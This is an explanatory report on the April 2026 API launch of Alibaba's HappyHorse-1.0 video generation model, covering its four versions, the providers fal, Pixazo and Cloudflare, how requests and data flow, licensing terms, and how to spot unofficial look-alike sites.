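# The HappyHorse-1.0 API launch on fal, Pixazo and Cloudflare, April 2026

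## HappyHorse-1.0 and its API launch in April 2026

HappyHorse-1.0 is a video generation model developed by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which opened it to outside software developers for a fee in the last days of April 2026. The user writes a prompt, such as a description of a cardboard train crossing a toy city at night, and the model generates a matching clip with a soundtrack. Most models of this kind start with random noise and refine it in steps until it resembles footage, so the same prompt sent twice will usually give two different results. HappyHorse can also work from images or an existing clip, and Alibaba offers these abilities as separate versions of the model.

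Many people use such models through a website, where they type a prompt and download a file, which is enough for a handful of clips. An API (application programming interface) lets one program request a service from another, here a generated video, so developers can build the model into their own products. An online shop's software could request a short clip for every item in the catalogue without anyone typing into a browser. Alibaba's workplace platform, Wukong, gives an idea of what such a connection makes possible. According to DingTalk Global (2026), a firm that serves users of Alibaba's office software, a shop's staff can describe a product's selling points and style to Wukong and get back a promotional video.

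To use an API, a developer opens an account with a provider, a company that offers access to the model. The developer then gets a key, a secret string that identifies the account in each request. Each request goes to an endpoint, which is an address or model name for one task. For example, the provider fal has four endpoints for HappyHorse, including one for making a clip from text and another for changing an existing clip.

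Developers appear to be able to use HappyHorse only through an API. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run the model on their own machines. Reports before the launch suggested that Alibaba would do the same. Atlas Cloud's *HappyHorse-1.0 Takes First Place, API Coming Soon* described the model as "set to be fully open-source", and in mid-April fal still reported that the team had announced an open release. After the launch, however, fal's *HappyHorse-1.0 The Top Ranked AI Video Model* (2026) confirmed that the model is closed source and that nobody will be able to license it. Because fal sells API access, it has an obvious interest in the model staying closed, but it is also an official partner of Alibaba, which makes its later statement better evidence than the earlier predictions.

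### Who built the model and who sells access

Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), a business group that Alibaba set up in March 2026 under its chief executive, Eddie Wu, built HappyHorse-1.0. TechNode (2026) reported that the group combines the research laboratory Tongyi Lab, the business that sells models as a service, the units behind Qwen (Alibaba's language models) and Wukong, and an AI innovation unit. HappyHorse came from the innovation unit, while Tongyi Lab develops Wan, Alibaba's older and separate line of video models. According to a Bloomberg report published in The Star as *Alibaba claims viral happy horse AI model in latest breakthrough* (2026), the best earlier Wan model stood about 20 places below HappyHorse in the ranking that made HappyHorse famous. Bloomberg added that Alibaba had not previously publicly discussed having several teams working on parallel creative tools.

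Sources disagree about which team is behind HappyHorse-1.0. In its press release, fal (2026) credits the Future Life Lab of Taotian, Alibaba's domestic e-commerce arm, and names Zhang Di as its leader. Zhang was previously a vice president at the video company Kuaishou and the technical architect of Kling, a rival video model. Wallstreetcn's *More Cards After HappyHorse?* (2026), citing informed sources, instead credits a Token Hub team under Zheng Bo. Both could be right if Zheng heads the wider unit and Zhang heads the laboratory inside it, but neither account establishes this. On its product page, fal also calls the story about Zhang and the laboratory unverified and traces it to the team's marketing materials. Alibaba itself has confirmed only the innovation unit.

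Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud computing business, sells access directly through Model Studio, its service for calling models. The service is called Bailian in China, and its programming interface is called DashScope. All three names appear in writing about the launch and refer to the same service.

None of the three outside providers made HappyHorse, so Alibaba Cloud's documentation is the closest source on what the model can do. fal, in San Francisco, runs a platform for generating images, video and audio, with more than 600 models. Pixazo is an AI model marketplace owned by Appy Pie LLP, an Indian maker of no-code software tools, and gives 2026 as its founding year. Cloudflare is best known for services that speed up and protect websites. It also runs AI Gateway, which, as Cloudflare's *Changelog* explains, lets customers call models from many companies through one API and pay for them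 on one bill. Cloudflare's page for the text-to-video version, *HappyHorse 1.0 T2V*, labels the model "third-party" and links to Alibaba Cloud's legal terms.

### From anonymous entry to announced product

HappyHorse first drew attention in early April, when it appeared without a company name on the Video Arena, a ranking run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. People vote there between pairs of clips without being told which models made them. HappyHorse took first place in both text-to-video and image-to-video. An advance notice from fal (2026) about its own launch puts the appearance around 7 April, while Wallstreetcn reports that the model took the top spot in the early hours of 8 April. Both dates could be right, since China is 15 hours ahead of California at that time of year.

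Speculation about the maker followed, with Tencent, Alibaba and an independent developer among the candidates. According to heise online's *Happy Horse*, the US publication The Information then named Alibaba, citing unnamed sources, and reported that Alibaba's cloud division was preparing a release for enterprise customers. Investors had also guessed it was Alibaba, whose shares rose by as much as 8% on Wednesday, 8 April.

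Alibaba acknowledged the anonymous model on Friday, 10 April. The first public statement was a post on X from a new account, which ForkLog's *Alibaba’s Happy Horse Tops Video Generator Rankings* (2026) reproduced. The team wrote that it belonged to the ATH AI Innovation Unit and that HappyHorse was "still in the stable". Alibaba confirmed to CNBC that the post was authentic, according to Invezz's *What is the HappyHorse AI model everyone is talking about?* (2026). Token Hub also told the press that day that the model was in internal testing and that an API would follow, according to Lv and Chen's *Alibaba Token Hub Is Behind Viral AI Video Model HappyHorse* (2026). A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that an API would follow.

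The better supported date for the acknowledgement is 10 April, although fal's product page gives 9 April. The page's sentence closely follows the wording of the Bloomberg report, which dates the disclosure to Friday, 10 April, and the post on X is also dated 10 April. The earlier date may come from a time zone difference, as the morning of 10 April in China was still 9 April in California.

In the post, the team warned that it had no official website and that any site people had seen was not its own. By then, several sites were presenting themselves as the home of HappyHorse and listing technical details. fal took much of its advance notice from such sites and advised readers to treat the details "as claimed, not confirmed". Some of those details later proved wrong.

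Atlas Cloud, another provider, expected the API on 30 April, while fal's notice, last updated on 17 April, promised access on 26 April. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba to open AI video model HappyHorse for testing on Apr 27* (2026), Alibaba said on Monday, 20 April, that invited enterprise clients could test the API on Bailian from 27 April and that a commercial launch would follow in May. The week before Alibaba's announcement, ByteDance had opened the API for its competing video model, Seedance 2.0, worldwide. In March, OpenAI had announced that it would shut down its own video model, Sora.

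### The opening, 26 to 29 April

Developers could read the documentation by 26 April, the day before the test. Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse text-to-video API reference* (2026) was last updated on that date, so an earlier version may have been online before then. The reference gives addresses for two regions, Singapore and Beijing. It requires a Model Studio key and does not mention an invitation. Its sample response records a task from the afternoon of 20 April, the day of Alibaba's announcement, which suggests that someone at Alibaba was already generating clips through the API a week before customers could.

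The two dates given for fal's opening probably refer to the same event. In its advance notice, fal said it would open at 9 PM Pacific on 26 April, which was midnight in New York and noon on 27 April in China. Its press release gives 27 April as the launch day. The newswire distributed the release only on the evening of 27 April in California, when it was already 28 April in UTC, so copies can be dated 28 April.

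The time difference also affects a claim in *Alibaba HappyHorse 1.0 API Is Live* (Genra, 2026). Genra, which sells its own video-making service, wrote on 28 April that fal had gone live before Alibaba's official announcement on Bailian. This compares a date in California with one in China. In China's time zone, fal's opening and the start of Alibaba's test fell on the same day, and Alibaba had not given a time.

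Sources differ on whether 27 April was a launch. Alibaba had announced a test for invited companies. DingTalk Global describes the start of "gray testing", a Chinese term for a release to a limited group of users, and Genra wrote on 28 April that full commercial availability would come in May. But fal called 27 April a launch, as did Creative Fabrica (2026), a design platform that works with Alibaba, in June.

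The descriptions are consistent because they refer to different ways of getting access. Alibaba announced a controlled test on its own platform, while any developer could open an account on fal, obtain a key and pay by the second from the first day. The commercial launch "in May" therefore referred to Alibaba's own service, and it was still a plan, since CnTechPost and Genra both wrote before May.

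The date Cloudflare opened access to HappyHorse-1.0 remains unknown. Cloudflare has separate pages for the text-to-video version and the image-to-video version (*HappyHorse 1.0 I2V*), but the text-to-video page has no launch date. Cloudflare's AI Gateway changelog, where an announcement might be expected, has no entry for HappyHorse.

Pixazo's date is easier to establish. The press release from Pixazo (2026) is datelined Noida, India, 29 April 2026, two days after fal's launch day. It announces four versions of the model, including one for lip-sync that has no counterpart among fal's four endpoints. Pixazo's blog post *Introducing HappyHorse 1.0 API at 30% Limited Time Discount on Pixazo* calls HappyHorse a "stylized image model", although the product it was selling generates video, which is another reason to compare Pixazo's descriptions with Alibaba's before relying on them.

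These three companies had no exclusive right to the model, and fal claimed only to be "among the first" official providers. EvoLink (2026), which sells access to several video models through one interface, listed HappyHorse as available on 27 April. It noted that the ranking site Artificial Analysis still showed the API price as "Coming soon". Genra counted Atlas Cloud among the sellers with same-day or nearly same-day access, and Atlas Cloud has published instructions for calling the model.

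Genra also named APIYI, but this is doubtful because APIYI (2026) dates its HappyHorse launch to July. APIYI's launch notice already lists version 1.1 for most tasks, and Alibaba released that version on 22 June, according to Wallstreetcn's *阿里巴巴发布视频生成模型HappyHorse 1.1*.

### The common specification

Alibaba Cloud, fal and Cloudflare all offer clips of 3 to 15 seconds at 720P or 1080P, in five aspect ratios, from widescreen to vertical. The clips include sound. fal advertises synchronized audio, and Alibaba Cloud's text-to-video reference has no setting to turn it on or off. Some reports give different lengths. Before the launch, fal found a figure of 5 to 8 seconds on an unofficial site, and after the launch Genra reported a maximum of 8 to 12 seconds. Alibaba Cloud's own limit is 15 seconds, and its default is 5 seconds.

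## Choosing a version: text, image, reference images or existing video

Alibaba Cloud offers HappyHorse-1.0 in four versions, which developers select by name in the request. The names end in t2v (text-to-video), i2v (image-to-video), r2v (reference-to-video) and video-edit, and providers use similar labels in their catalogues. The versions differ in the material the developer supplies, from a sentence to a finished clip.

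All four versions return one clip per request, at 1080P unless the developer asks for 720P. The developer can also set a seed, a number that fixes the random starting point of a generation. Reusing a seed makes it easier to get a similar clip, but Alibaba Cloud warns that the result may still differ.

Alibaba Cloud also puts a HappyHorse watermark in the lower right corner of every clip unless the developer turns it off. Pixazo leaves it off by default, so a developer who moves from Pixazo to Alibaba Cloud will start getting marked clips unless they change the setting. Cloudflare has the setting but gives no default, and fal doesn't have it.

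### Text-to-video

Text-to-video needs only a prompt. The developer can also set the length and choose one of five aspect ratios: 16:9 (widescreen, the default), 9:16 (vertical, for phones), 1:1, 4:3 and 3:4. The model generates anything the prompt doesn't specify, including faces, camera movement and the soundtrack.

Alibaba Cloud accepts prompts in Chinese or English of up to 2,500 characters, or about 400 English words. It cuts off any text beyond that, so instructions at the end of a longer prompt may have no effect. Pixazo's *Happy Horse 1.0 API* lists a higher limit for the same version, 5,000 characters in Latin script. The lower limit is safer because it comes from the model's maker.

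Text-to-video suits scenes that don't need to show a particular person or product. Cloudflare's examples include a dog running through tall grass, in a vertical format for social media, and clouds drifting across a mountain range. Text-to-video is a poor choice for a series with a recurring character because the same prompt usually gives a different result each time. A written description is also unlikely to reproduce the label on a real bottle.

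### Image-to-video

Image-to-video uses a picture as the first frame of the clip. According to Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse image-to-video (first frame) API reference* (2026), the developer must supply exactly one image, as a JPEG, PNG or WebP file of at most 10 MB. Each side must be at least 300 pixels, and the longer side can be at most 2.5 times the shorter. The prompt is optional and can be in any language.

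The clip takes its aspect ratio from the image, so there is no separate setting for it. The resolution setting controls roughly how many pixels each frame contains. A widescreen frame at 720P usually has 1280 × 720 pixels, or about 920,000, so a square image should give a clip of around 960 × 960. A shop that wants the same advertisement in vertical and widescreen formats would have to prepare two images.

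Developers can set the first frame but not the last, so they cannot make the clip end on a particular picture, such as a company logo. Some competing models allow this. Vidu Q3 Pro, listed in Cloudflare's *Models* catalogue, accepts both a start frame and an end frame.

Cloudflare's version of HappyHorse image-to-video has one extra field, negative_prompt. In other image and video models, a negative prompt describes what to leave out. Alibaba Cloud documents no such field for HappyHorse, and Cloudflare does not explain what it does, so developers should test it before relying on it.

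Image-to-video works best when the opening picture is already final, such as a product photograph or a poster. A developer can also build a sequence longer than 15 seconds by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, although a new soundtrack will start at each join. The main weakness is that one picture shows a person or object from only one side, so if the camera moves around a shoe, for example, the model has to invent the other side.

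### Reference-to-video

Reference-to-video also starts from images, but they show who or what should appear in the clip, not its first frame. The labels are easy to mix up because Cloudflare calls the single picture in image-to-video a "reference image", and fal lists its reference-to-video endpoint under "image-to-video". The number of images is a better guide, since only reference-to-video accepts more than one image without a source video.

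Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse reference-to-video API reference* (2026) requires a prompt and one to nine images. The prompt refers to the images as character1, character2 and so on, in the order they appear in the request. A "character" can also be an object. In Alibaba's sample request, character1 is a woman in a red qipao (a fitted Chinese dress), character2 is a folding fan and character3 is a pair of earrings. The prompt describes a side shot of the woman, then a low-angle shot as she opens the fan and the earrings swing, and finally a close-up of her face.

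Swapping two images in the list swaps their roles in the scene. Pixazo adds that a prompt mentioning character3 needs at least three images.

Each image must measure at least 400 pixels on its shorter side and can be up to 10 MB. Alibaba Cloud recommends 720P or higher and warns that small, blurry or heavily compressed images lower the quality of the clip. The images don't determine the clip's shape, so the developer can choose any of the five aspect ratios as well as the length. JPEG, PNG and WebP files are safe choices. Alibaba Cloud accepts BMP files for reference-to-video but not for image-to-video, while fal lists them for image-to-video but not for reference-to-video.

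Alibaba's documentation gives two ways of naming the images. *HappyHorse -- Generate a video from reference images*, on another Alibaba site, Qwen Cloud, covers the same version at the same server address but uses "[Image 1]" and "[Image 2]" instead of character1 and character2. Both may well work, since both number the images in order and the prompt is ordinary text. fal and Pixazo use character1, so it is the better starting point for version 1.0. If the model mixes up two subjects, a three-second clip is enough to test the other form.

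The setting, poses and voices still come from the prompt and the model. Alibaba Cloud says this version preserves the subjects in the images, and fal promises that they will stay consistent across the clip, but neither gives a measurement of the likeness. Even so, this is the only version designed to put the same person or product into a new scene each time.

### Video edit

Video edit changes an existing clip according to a written instruction. fal distinguishes global edits to the whole picture, such as turning a summer scene into winter, from local edits to one element, such as replacing a coffee cup with a glass of wine. fal says the model preserves the structure, composition and motion of the original in both cases.

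The developer supplies one clip, a prompt and up to five optional reference images. In Alibaba's example, the only reference image shows a striped sweater, and the prompt is to dress a horse-headed character in it. Pixazo's longest example uses all five images, for a sweater, a prop, a picture on the wall, the floor and the curtains. The image names differ from those in reference-to-video. fal uses @Image1 to @Image5, while Pixazo's examples use "image 1".

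Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse video editing API reference* (2026) lists the input requirements as MP4 or MOV clips of 3 to 60 seconds, up to 100 MB, with more than 8 frames per second. But the model processes only the first 15 seconds. To edit a full minute, a developer would have to cut it into four pieces and edit each one separately, and the edit might not look quite the same in all four. Length and aspect ratio come from the source clip and have no settings of their own.

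The providers disagree on the permitted dimensions:

- Alibaba Cloud requires at least 360 pixels on the shorter side and allows very long, narrow clips, up to 8:1.
- fal's *Happy Horse Video Edit* accepts 320 pixels on the shorter side, but limits the longer side to 2,160 pixels and the shape to 2.5:1.

An ordinary 1080P clip meets both sets of limits. A standard 4K clip, which is 3,840 pixels wide, exceeds fal's limit, so the developer would have to shrink it first.

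Video edit is also the only version with a setting for sound. At fal and Pixazo, the developer can choose "origin", which keeps the source clip's soundtrack, or "auto", which allows the model to generate a new one. The default is "auto", so "origin" is probably the better choice for clips with speech. Alibaba Cloud's reference of 26 April does not list this setting, but Alibaba's service probably supports it. According to Pixazo's documentation, Alibaba's interface, DashScope, downloads the source clip directly, which suggests that Pixazo passes edit requests on to Alibaba.

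Editing suits footage that is nearly right, such as a finished advertisement that needs a different jacket or season. It can cost more than generating a clip of the same length because a provider may charge for the source clip as well as the result.

### The lip-sync version that Pixazo announced

In a press release carried by TechIntelPro as *Pixazo API Launches Alibaba’s HappyHorse 1.0 and Minimax Music 2.6* (2026), Pixazo says the lip-sync version matches facial movements to audio and recommends it for virtual presenters and localized content. A developer could reasonably expect to upload a recording and get back a video of a face speaking those words.

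Pixazo documents no endpoint that does this. Its four endpoints are text-to-video, image-to-video, reference-to-video and video-to-video, which is its name for video edit. These match the four versions at Alibaba Cloud and fal. The press release listed Lip Sync instead of reference-to-video.

The confusion probably arose because "lip-sync" can mean two different things:

- **Generating speech with matching lips.** The model creates the voice and the mouth movements together from the prompt. The developer can ask for a character to speak but cannot supply the voice.
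- **Driving a face from a recording.** The developer supplies an audio file, and the model moves the mouth to fit it. The voice and timing stay exactly as recorded.

According to fal (2026), HappyHorse-1.0 generates dialogue, background sound and effects along with the frames, instead of making a silent video and adding sound afterwards. No documented version at Alibaba Cloud, fal, Pixazo or Cloudflare accepts an audio file. The same seems to be true of image-to-video in the later version 1.1, which APIYI's *HappyHorse Image-to-Video API Reference* describes as having "no audio-driven support".

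The press release therefore seems to have presented a feature of the model as a separate version. fal's labels could cause the same misunderstanding, since its reference-to-video endpoint is tagged "lipsync" but accepts only text and images.

fal lists seven languages for lip-sync: Mandarin, Cantonese, English, Japanese, Korean, German and French. The design platform Picsart counts six, but only because it treats Mandarin and Cantonese as one. Alibaba Cloud's references for the four versions do not mention spoken languages at all, so the list rests on companies that sell access to the model. The language of the speech can also differ from that of the prompt. Alibaba Cloud supports only Chinese and English prompts for text-to-video, so a developer who wants German speech would presumably write the prompt in English and include the German line.

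Generated speech works for a short scene in which any suitable voice will do, but not for dubbing an existing interview or using a voice-over that an actor has already recorded. Video edit does not solve this problem. A developer could combine a photograph and a recording into a clip and submit it for editing, but the model preserves the source's motion, and a photograph has none. Nothing in the documentation suggests that the mouth would follow the recording.

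Other models are built for this job. In November 2025, Pixazo launched separate lip-sync APIs based on models from Sync and Kling (Pixazo, 2025). Cloudflare lists Pruna AI's P-Video-Avatar, which makes a talking head from one portrait and an audio file. Its catalogue also includes ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which accepts up to three audio files as references.

### Which provider offers which version

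fal and Pixazo offer all four versions, as Alibaba Cloud does. Cloudflare offers only two versions of HappyHorse-1.0. Its catalogue also includes reference-to-video, but only for HappyHorse 1.1, and Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 R2V* describes the same range of one to nine images.

| Version of HappyHorse-1.0 | fal | Pixazo | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image-to-video | Yes | Yes | Yes |
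| Reference-to-video | Yes | Yes, though missing from the press release | No, only for version 1.1 |
| Video edit | Yes | Yes, as video-to-video | Not listed |
| Lip-sync from a recording | No | Announced, but no documented endpoint | No |

The Cloudflare column relies on a copy of the catalogue that already includes version 1.1, so the copy dates from after that version's release in June. Nothing suggests that Cloudflare offered more versions of 1.0 in April and later withdrew them, though it is possible.

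### Example: a 10-second advertisement with a recurring presenter

Suppose a kitchen equipment company wants a series of 10-second advertisements with the same presenter, starting with one for a kettle. The choice is between image-to-video and reference-to-video. Text-to-video is unsuitable because the presenter would probably change between advertisements and the kettle would not be the company's own.

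With image-to-video, the company would need a picture that already shows the presenter in the kitchen with the kettle, framed exactly as the clip should begin. The next advertisement, for a toaster, would need another picture, and a vertical version of either would need one more. If the presenter stood side-on in the picture and then turned to the camera, the model would have to invent most of the face. The result might look convincing but not resemble the presenter.

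With reference-to-video, the company needs one clear photograph of the presenter and one of the kettle. The request lists the presenter first and the kettle second, and the prompt could read: "In a bright kitchen, character1 lifts character2, pours a cup of tea and smiles at the camera." The developer sets the length to 10 seconds and the aspect ratio to 9:16 for phones. For the toaster, the developer replaces the second image and rewrites the action, but keeps the same photograph of the presenter throughout the series.

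The company can also make a widescreen version from the same pictures by changing the aspect ratio, but the result will be a new performance rather than a wider view of the same one. It would have to use fal, Pixazo or Alibaba Cloud, because Cloudflare does not offer reference-to-video for version 1.0.

The presenter's voice is harder to keep consistent. No version accepts a voice sample, so the voice could change between advertisements even if the presenter looks the same. The simplest solution is to have the presenter demonstrate the product without speaking and add recorded narration afterwards. If the presenter has to speak on camera, the company could run the finished clip through a separate lip-sync service.

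Video edit can help when the advertisements differ only slightly. If the kettle also comes in red, the developer can submit the finished clip, ask for a red kettle and set the sound to "origin", which keeps the original soundtrack, including the presenter's voice. The 10-second clip is within the 15-second limit. Image-to-video is still better for an advertisement that has to open on an exact picture, such as an approved photograph of the packaging.

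## Choosing a provider and reading its terms

Alibaba Cloud, fal, Pixazo and Cloudflare all sold the same model, so the choice between them depends mostly on the contract and on who handles the data. Alibaba Cloud suits a buyer who wants a named region and doesn't want prompts to pass through another company. fal was the easiest place to start, and Cloudflare best suits companies that already use its services. Pixazo's public statements about the model contain enough errors that a buyer should run a cheap test before relying on them.

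| | Alibaba Cloud | fal | Pixazo | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer needs | A key for one region | An account and a key | A key and a prepaid balance | An account and a token, possibly also an Alibaba Cloud key |
| Who runs the model | Alibaba Cloud | Not stated, probably Alibaba | Probably Alibaba Cloud | Almost certainly Alibaba Cloud |
| Terms to read first | Alibaba Cloud's | fal's | Pixazo's API terms | Cloudflare's and Alibaba Cloud's |

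### Accounts, keys and regions

Alibaba Cloud requires the key, the server address and the model to belong to the same region, either Singapore or Beijing for HappyHorse. A request sent to the Beijing address with a Singapore key will fail, so a company with customers in both places may need two keys.

A provider may run a model outside the region it names. Alibaba Cloud's *Model lifecycle and updates* (2026) describes a global mode for some other models, in which Alibaba stores data in Virginia but may run the model anywhere in the world. A buyer with strict rules on data location should therefore ask both where the provider stores data and where it runs the model.

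Besides the API, fal has a web playground for trying the model without a key. The launch page on fal's site doesn't list a region, so a buyer who needs a specific one will have to ask.

Pixazo charges a prepaid wallet. According to Pixazo, a request fails with the message "Insufficient Balance" when the wallet runs low. An online shop that makes clips automatically would need a low-balance alert, or its video production could stop overnight.

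Cloudflare asks for an account number and a token, but the developer may also need a second account. Cloudflare's sample replies for HappyHorse-1.0 list the key source as "BYOK" ("bring your own key"), which normally means that the customer supplies a key from the company behind the model. The sample in Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 T2V* has "Unified" instead, which probably refers to paying for everything on one Cloudflare bill. The samples may only reflect how Cloudflare ran its own tests, so the dashboard is worth checking before relying on a single bill.

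### Where the prompts go

In May 2026, Cloudflare labelled the text-to-video version "Proxied", meaning that Cloudflare passed requests on to another server. By late September, it had replaced that label with "Third-party" and added another, "Zero data retention". "Third-party" is vaguer about the route requests take, but the route probably stayed the same. Cloudflare still sent readers to Alibaba Cloud for the licence and to Model Studio for more information.

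When a developer uses HappyHorse-1.0 through Cloudflare, Cloudflare checks the token and forwards the request to Alibaba Cloud, which generates the clip. Cloudflare then returns an address where the developer can download it. Both companies therefore receive the prompt and any image the developer supplies. A firm whose security rules forbid sending material to Alibaba would still break them by using the model through Cloudflare.

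"Zero data retention" usually means that a company deletes prompts and results once it has finished processing them. The term doesn't cover where the processing happens, and Cloudflare's page doesn't make clear whether the promise applies to Cloudflare, Alibaba Cloud or both. Even under such a promise, the finished clip has to be stored somewhere until the customer downloads it. A buyer who depends on the promise, such as an agency working on an unannounced product, should get its scope and time limits in writing.

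The label also applies only to a specific model. In October, Cloudflare still marked HappyHorse 1.1 as "Third-party" but did not list zero data retention for it. A customer who moved from 1.0 to 1.1 by changing the model name could have lost the promise of zero data retention without noticing.

Pixazo probably sends its customers' prompts to Alibaba. It mentions Alibaba's DashScope interface, and its sample request uses a picture from Alibaba's documentation server. Pixazo delivers the finished videos from R2, Cloudflare's file storage service.

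fal does not say on its launch page whether the model runs on its own machines or on Alibaba's. Since fal also says that nobody can license the model, Alibaba's machines seem likelier, although the two companies could have a private arrangement. Some smaller sellers are more open about this. EmpirioLabs' *HappyHorse-1.0* names Alibaba Cloud as the provider and Singapore as the location, and answers "No" under "Native inference", which appears to mean that EmpirioLabs does not run the model itself.

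Input images can leak before they reach the model. For image-to-video, Pixazo requires the opening image to be at a publicly reachable web address. If a company uploads a photograph of an unreleased phone to an ordinary public folder, anyone who finds the address can see it. A presigned link is safer because it gives access to one file and then expires.

### Rights, prohibited content and moderation

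DataNorth's *Alibaba Launches HappyHorse-1.0* reports that fal "guarantees full commercial rights for all generated outputs", but a news article does not bind fal. A buyer who wants to use the clips commercially needs to find the same promise in fal's terms of service or in a signed contract.

A promise of commercial rights lets the customer use the clip in a business, but it may not give the customer ownership or require the provider to pay if someone else sues over the clip. National law decides whether anyone can own the copyright in a generated video, and a provider cannot change that by contract.

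Pixazo has written that customers may use HappyHorse output commercially under its API terms. That claim comes from a blog post that describes HappyHorse as an image generator, so the API terms are the only safe basis for commercial use. Pixazo also says customers are responsible for the rights to any reference images, which is a sensible rule with any provider. If a shop uploads a photographer's picture of a model, it needs permission from the photographer and probably from the model too.

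Cloudflare's customers have to read both their own contract with Cloudflare and the Alibaba Cloud terms behind the licence link. A customer who brings an Alibaba Cloud key also has a direct contract with Alibaba. A prompt could be acceptable to one company but break the other's rules, so developers could safely build only what both companies allow.

Neither fal's launch page nor Cloudflare's model page lists prohibited subjects. Providers normally put those limits in their acceptable use policies, so a developer should check there for rules on real people, sexual content, violence, political advertising and trademarks before designing a product around the model. An app that lets users animate photographs of their friends, for instance, depends heavily on the rules about real people.

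Moderation can also differ between sellers of the same model. Runware, another API provider, describes two optional checks in *HappyHorse-1.0*. One screens the prompt and input images before generation and rejects a flagged request without charging for it. The other checks the finished video, either at key frames or frame by frame, for a small extra charge. The first check does not cover input videos, so a user could submit an objectionable clip for editing without it being flagged at that stage.

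Runware leaves these checks to the developer, and another provider may apply its own without offering a setting to control them. A public app therefore needs its own checks on uploads and finished clips, and a sensible message for users when a provider refuses a request.

Before paying, a buyer should be able to find answers to these questions in the terms:

- Who owns the finished clip, and does the licence continue after the account closes?
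- May the provider, or Alibaba, train models on the prompts and images?
- How long do the companies involved keep the material, and can the customer have it deleted?
- Who pays if a third party claims that a clip infringes its rights?
- How much notice does the provider give before withdrawing a model?

If the standard terms don't answer an important question, a buyer can ask the provider's sales team. fal offers separate enterprise pricing, so a large buyer can also try to negotiate the terms when discussing price.

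### Why nobody could run the model themselves

Companies cannot run HappyHorse on their own machines because Alibaba did not release the model's weights. If they could, many of these questions would disappear, because prompts would stay within the company and no provider could withdraw the model. A company would also need software to run the weights and suitable graphics processors, which it could rent easily enough.

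Several websites promised otherwise in April. happyhorseguide.pages.dev's *#1 on Artificial Analysis Video Leaderboard* expected the full weights and the code for running them in the second quarter of 2026, and said the community would be able to host the model. The prediction was plausible, since Alibaba publishes some of its models. For example, Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* lists an open-source version of the Qwen3.8 language model from August 2026.

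The model was not available for licensing either, so a company could not buy a private copy. Developers could not retrain it on their own footage or use it offline. In late October, months after the promised release date, fal still described the model as closed.

Any site that offers a download of HappyHorse-1.0 is therefore suspect. The file is probably a different model or something harmful, and a leaked copy would have no licence. A company that must keep its footage on its own machines needs a video model with published weights instead.

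### Telling an authorised route from a look-alike site

fal itself ran into this problem before the launch. In fal's *How to use HappyHorse-1.0 in 2026?* (2026), last updated on 22 April, the writer tested the model through happyhorse.app because it was the only working route available. The note warned that the site had no connection with the HappyHorse team. fal could not confirm that the clips came from HappyHorse at all.

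The site charged about $4 for a five-second clip with sound, while fal later charged $1.40 for the same length at 1080P. Its controls also differed from those in Alibaba's documentation. Users could choose clips of 5 to 10 seconds, turn the sound off and set a "creativity" slider from 0 to 1. Alibaba's API allows a wider range of lengths, and its documentation doesn't list a sound switch or a creativity setting for text-to-video.

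These differences do not prove that the site used another model, because a web app can add its own controls, for example by rewriting the prompt before sending it to the model. The timing is also inconclusive. Alibaba Cloud's Beijing release list dates the text-to-video version to 21 April, so somebody could have had access by 22 April, although the test for invited companies was still five days away.

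Despite its own warning, fal captioned the test clips as HappyHorse output and called the model's lip-sync "best-in-class". That praise may describe another model's output. A developer comparing video models should ignore any sample from before the launch unless it is clear who generated it and how.

The version number is often the quickest way to check a provider's claims. happyhorse15.pages.dev's *HappyHorse 1.5 API* advertises version 1.5 with 4K video. Alibaba Cloud lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 for Beijing but not 1.5, and neither goes above 1080P. The site advertising 1.5 sends visitors to Atlas Cloud for a key. Atlas Cloud does sell HappyHorse, but a mention on another company's page doesn't prove that version 1.5 exists.

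Web addresses can mislead too. Both of these unofficial sites have addresses ending in pages.dev, a domain where Cloudflare's customers can publish their own websites. Cloudflare does not write or approve the content of these sites. Its own HappyHorse pages are in its developer documentation, which developers can reach from Cloudflare's home page.

The safest approach is to note the exact model name and limits in Alibaba Cloud's documentation, then check them against the provider's own catalogue. The provider should also name the company that takes the payment and link to its terms. A claim to be an "official partner" is weaker evidence, because any site can make it. In fal's case, the site's detailed endpoints and the early date of its access support the claim.

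Comparing an unknown site's clips with Alibaba Cloud's cannot settle the question, since even the genuine model may not repeat itself.

### A vendor page that described the wrong product

Even a provider that sells the model can publish incorrect information about it. The Pixazo blog post that wrongly described HappyHorse as an image model recommended it for illustrations, mascots and storyboards. The post contradicts Pixazo's own documentation on almost every detail specific to the model.

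| | Pixazo's blog post | Pixazo's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Result | PNG, JPG or WebP image | MP4 video |
| Size | 512 pixels to 4K | 720P or 1080P |
| Time needed | About 4 seconds | Nearly 2 minutes in one sample |
| Same seed | Always gives the same image | May give a different clip |
| Basis of the price | Each request | Each second of video |

The documentation is far more credible than the post because it contains complete requests and its limits largely match Alibaba Cloud's. The post matches nothing Alibaba has published about HappyHorse, and it links to the page that contradicts it.

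The header for the key in the post is correct, as is the advice to check for a result every 5 to 10 seconds, and both apply to everything Pixazo sells. The post's errors concern HappyHorse itself, which suggests that someone filled in a standard announcement without having used the model.

A buyer who trusted the post could have badly underestimated the cost. It listed a standard price of $0.020 per request, or $0.014 with the launch discount, so 1,000 results would cost $14 at the discounted price. At fal's price, 1,000 five-second clips at 1080P would cost $1,400. Pixazo also charges by the second, but in June the amounts were missing from the price table in its documentation. The post also recommended choosing another model for photorealistic work, so some buyers may have rejected HappyHorse for a weakness it doesn't have.

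The same check works for any vendor. The developer looks at the sample request and result format, because a mistake there would break customers' programs and someone would probably report it. If those details differ from the sales text, generating one three-second clip at 720P will show what the service returns and charges.

### How long the access lasted

HappyHorse-1.0 was Alibaba's newest HappyHorse model for about eight weeks. Alibaba Cloud added its four versions to the Beijing list between 21 and 26 April, and Qwen Cloud's *Model releases* dates the series to 27 April. Version 1.1 appeared on the Beijing list on 16 June. Wallstreetcn gave its release date as 22 June, which is probably when it was publicly announced.

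Alibaba released version 1.1 for text-to-video, image-to-video and reference-to-video but not for video editing, so developers who only edited clips still had a reason to use the April model, 1.0. In late July, APIYI's *HappyHorse video series officially on sale* (2026) still listed 1.0 for editing.

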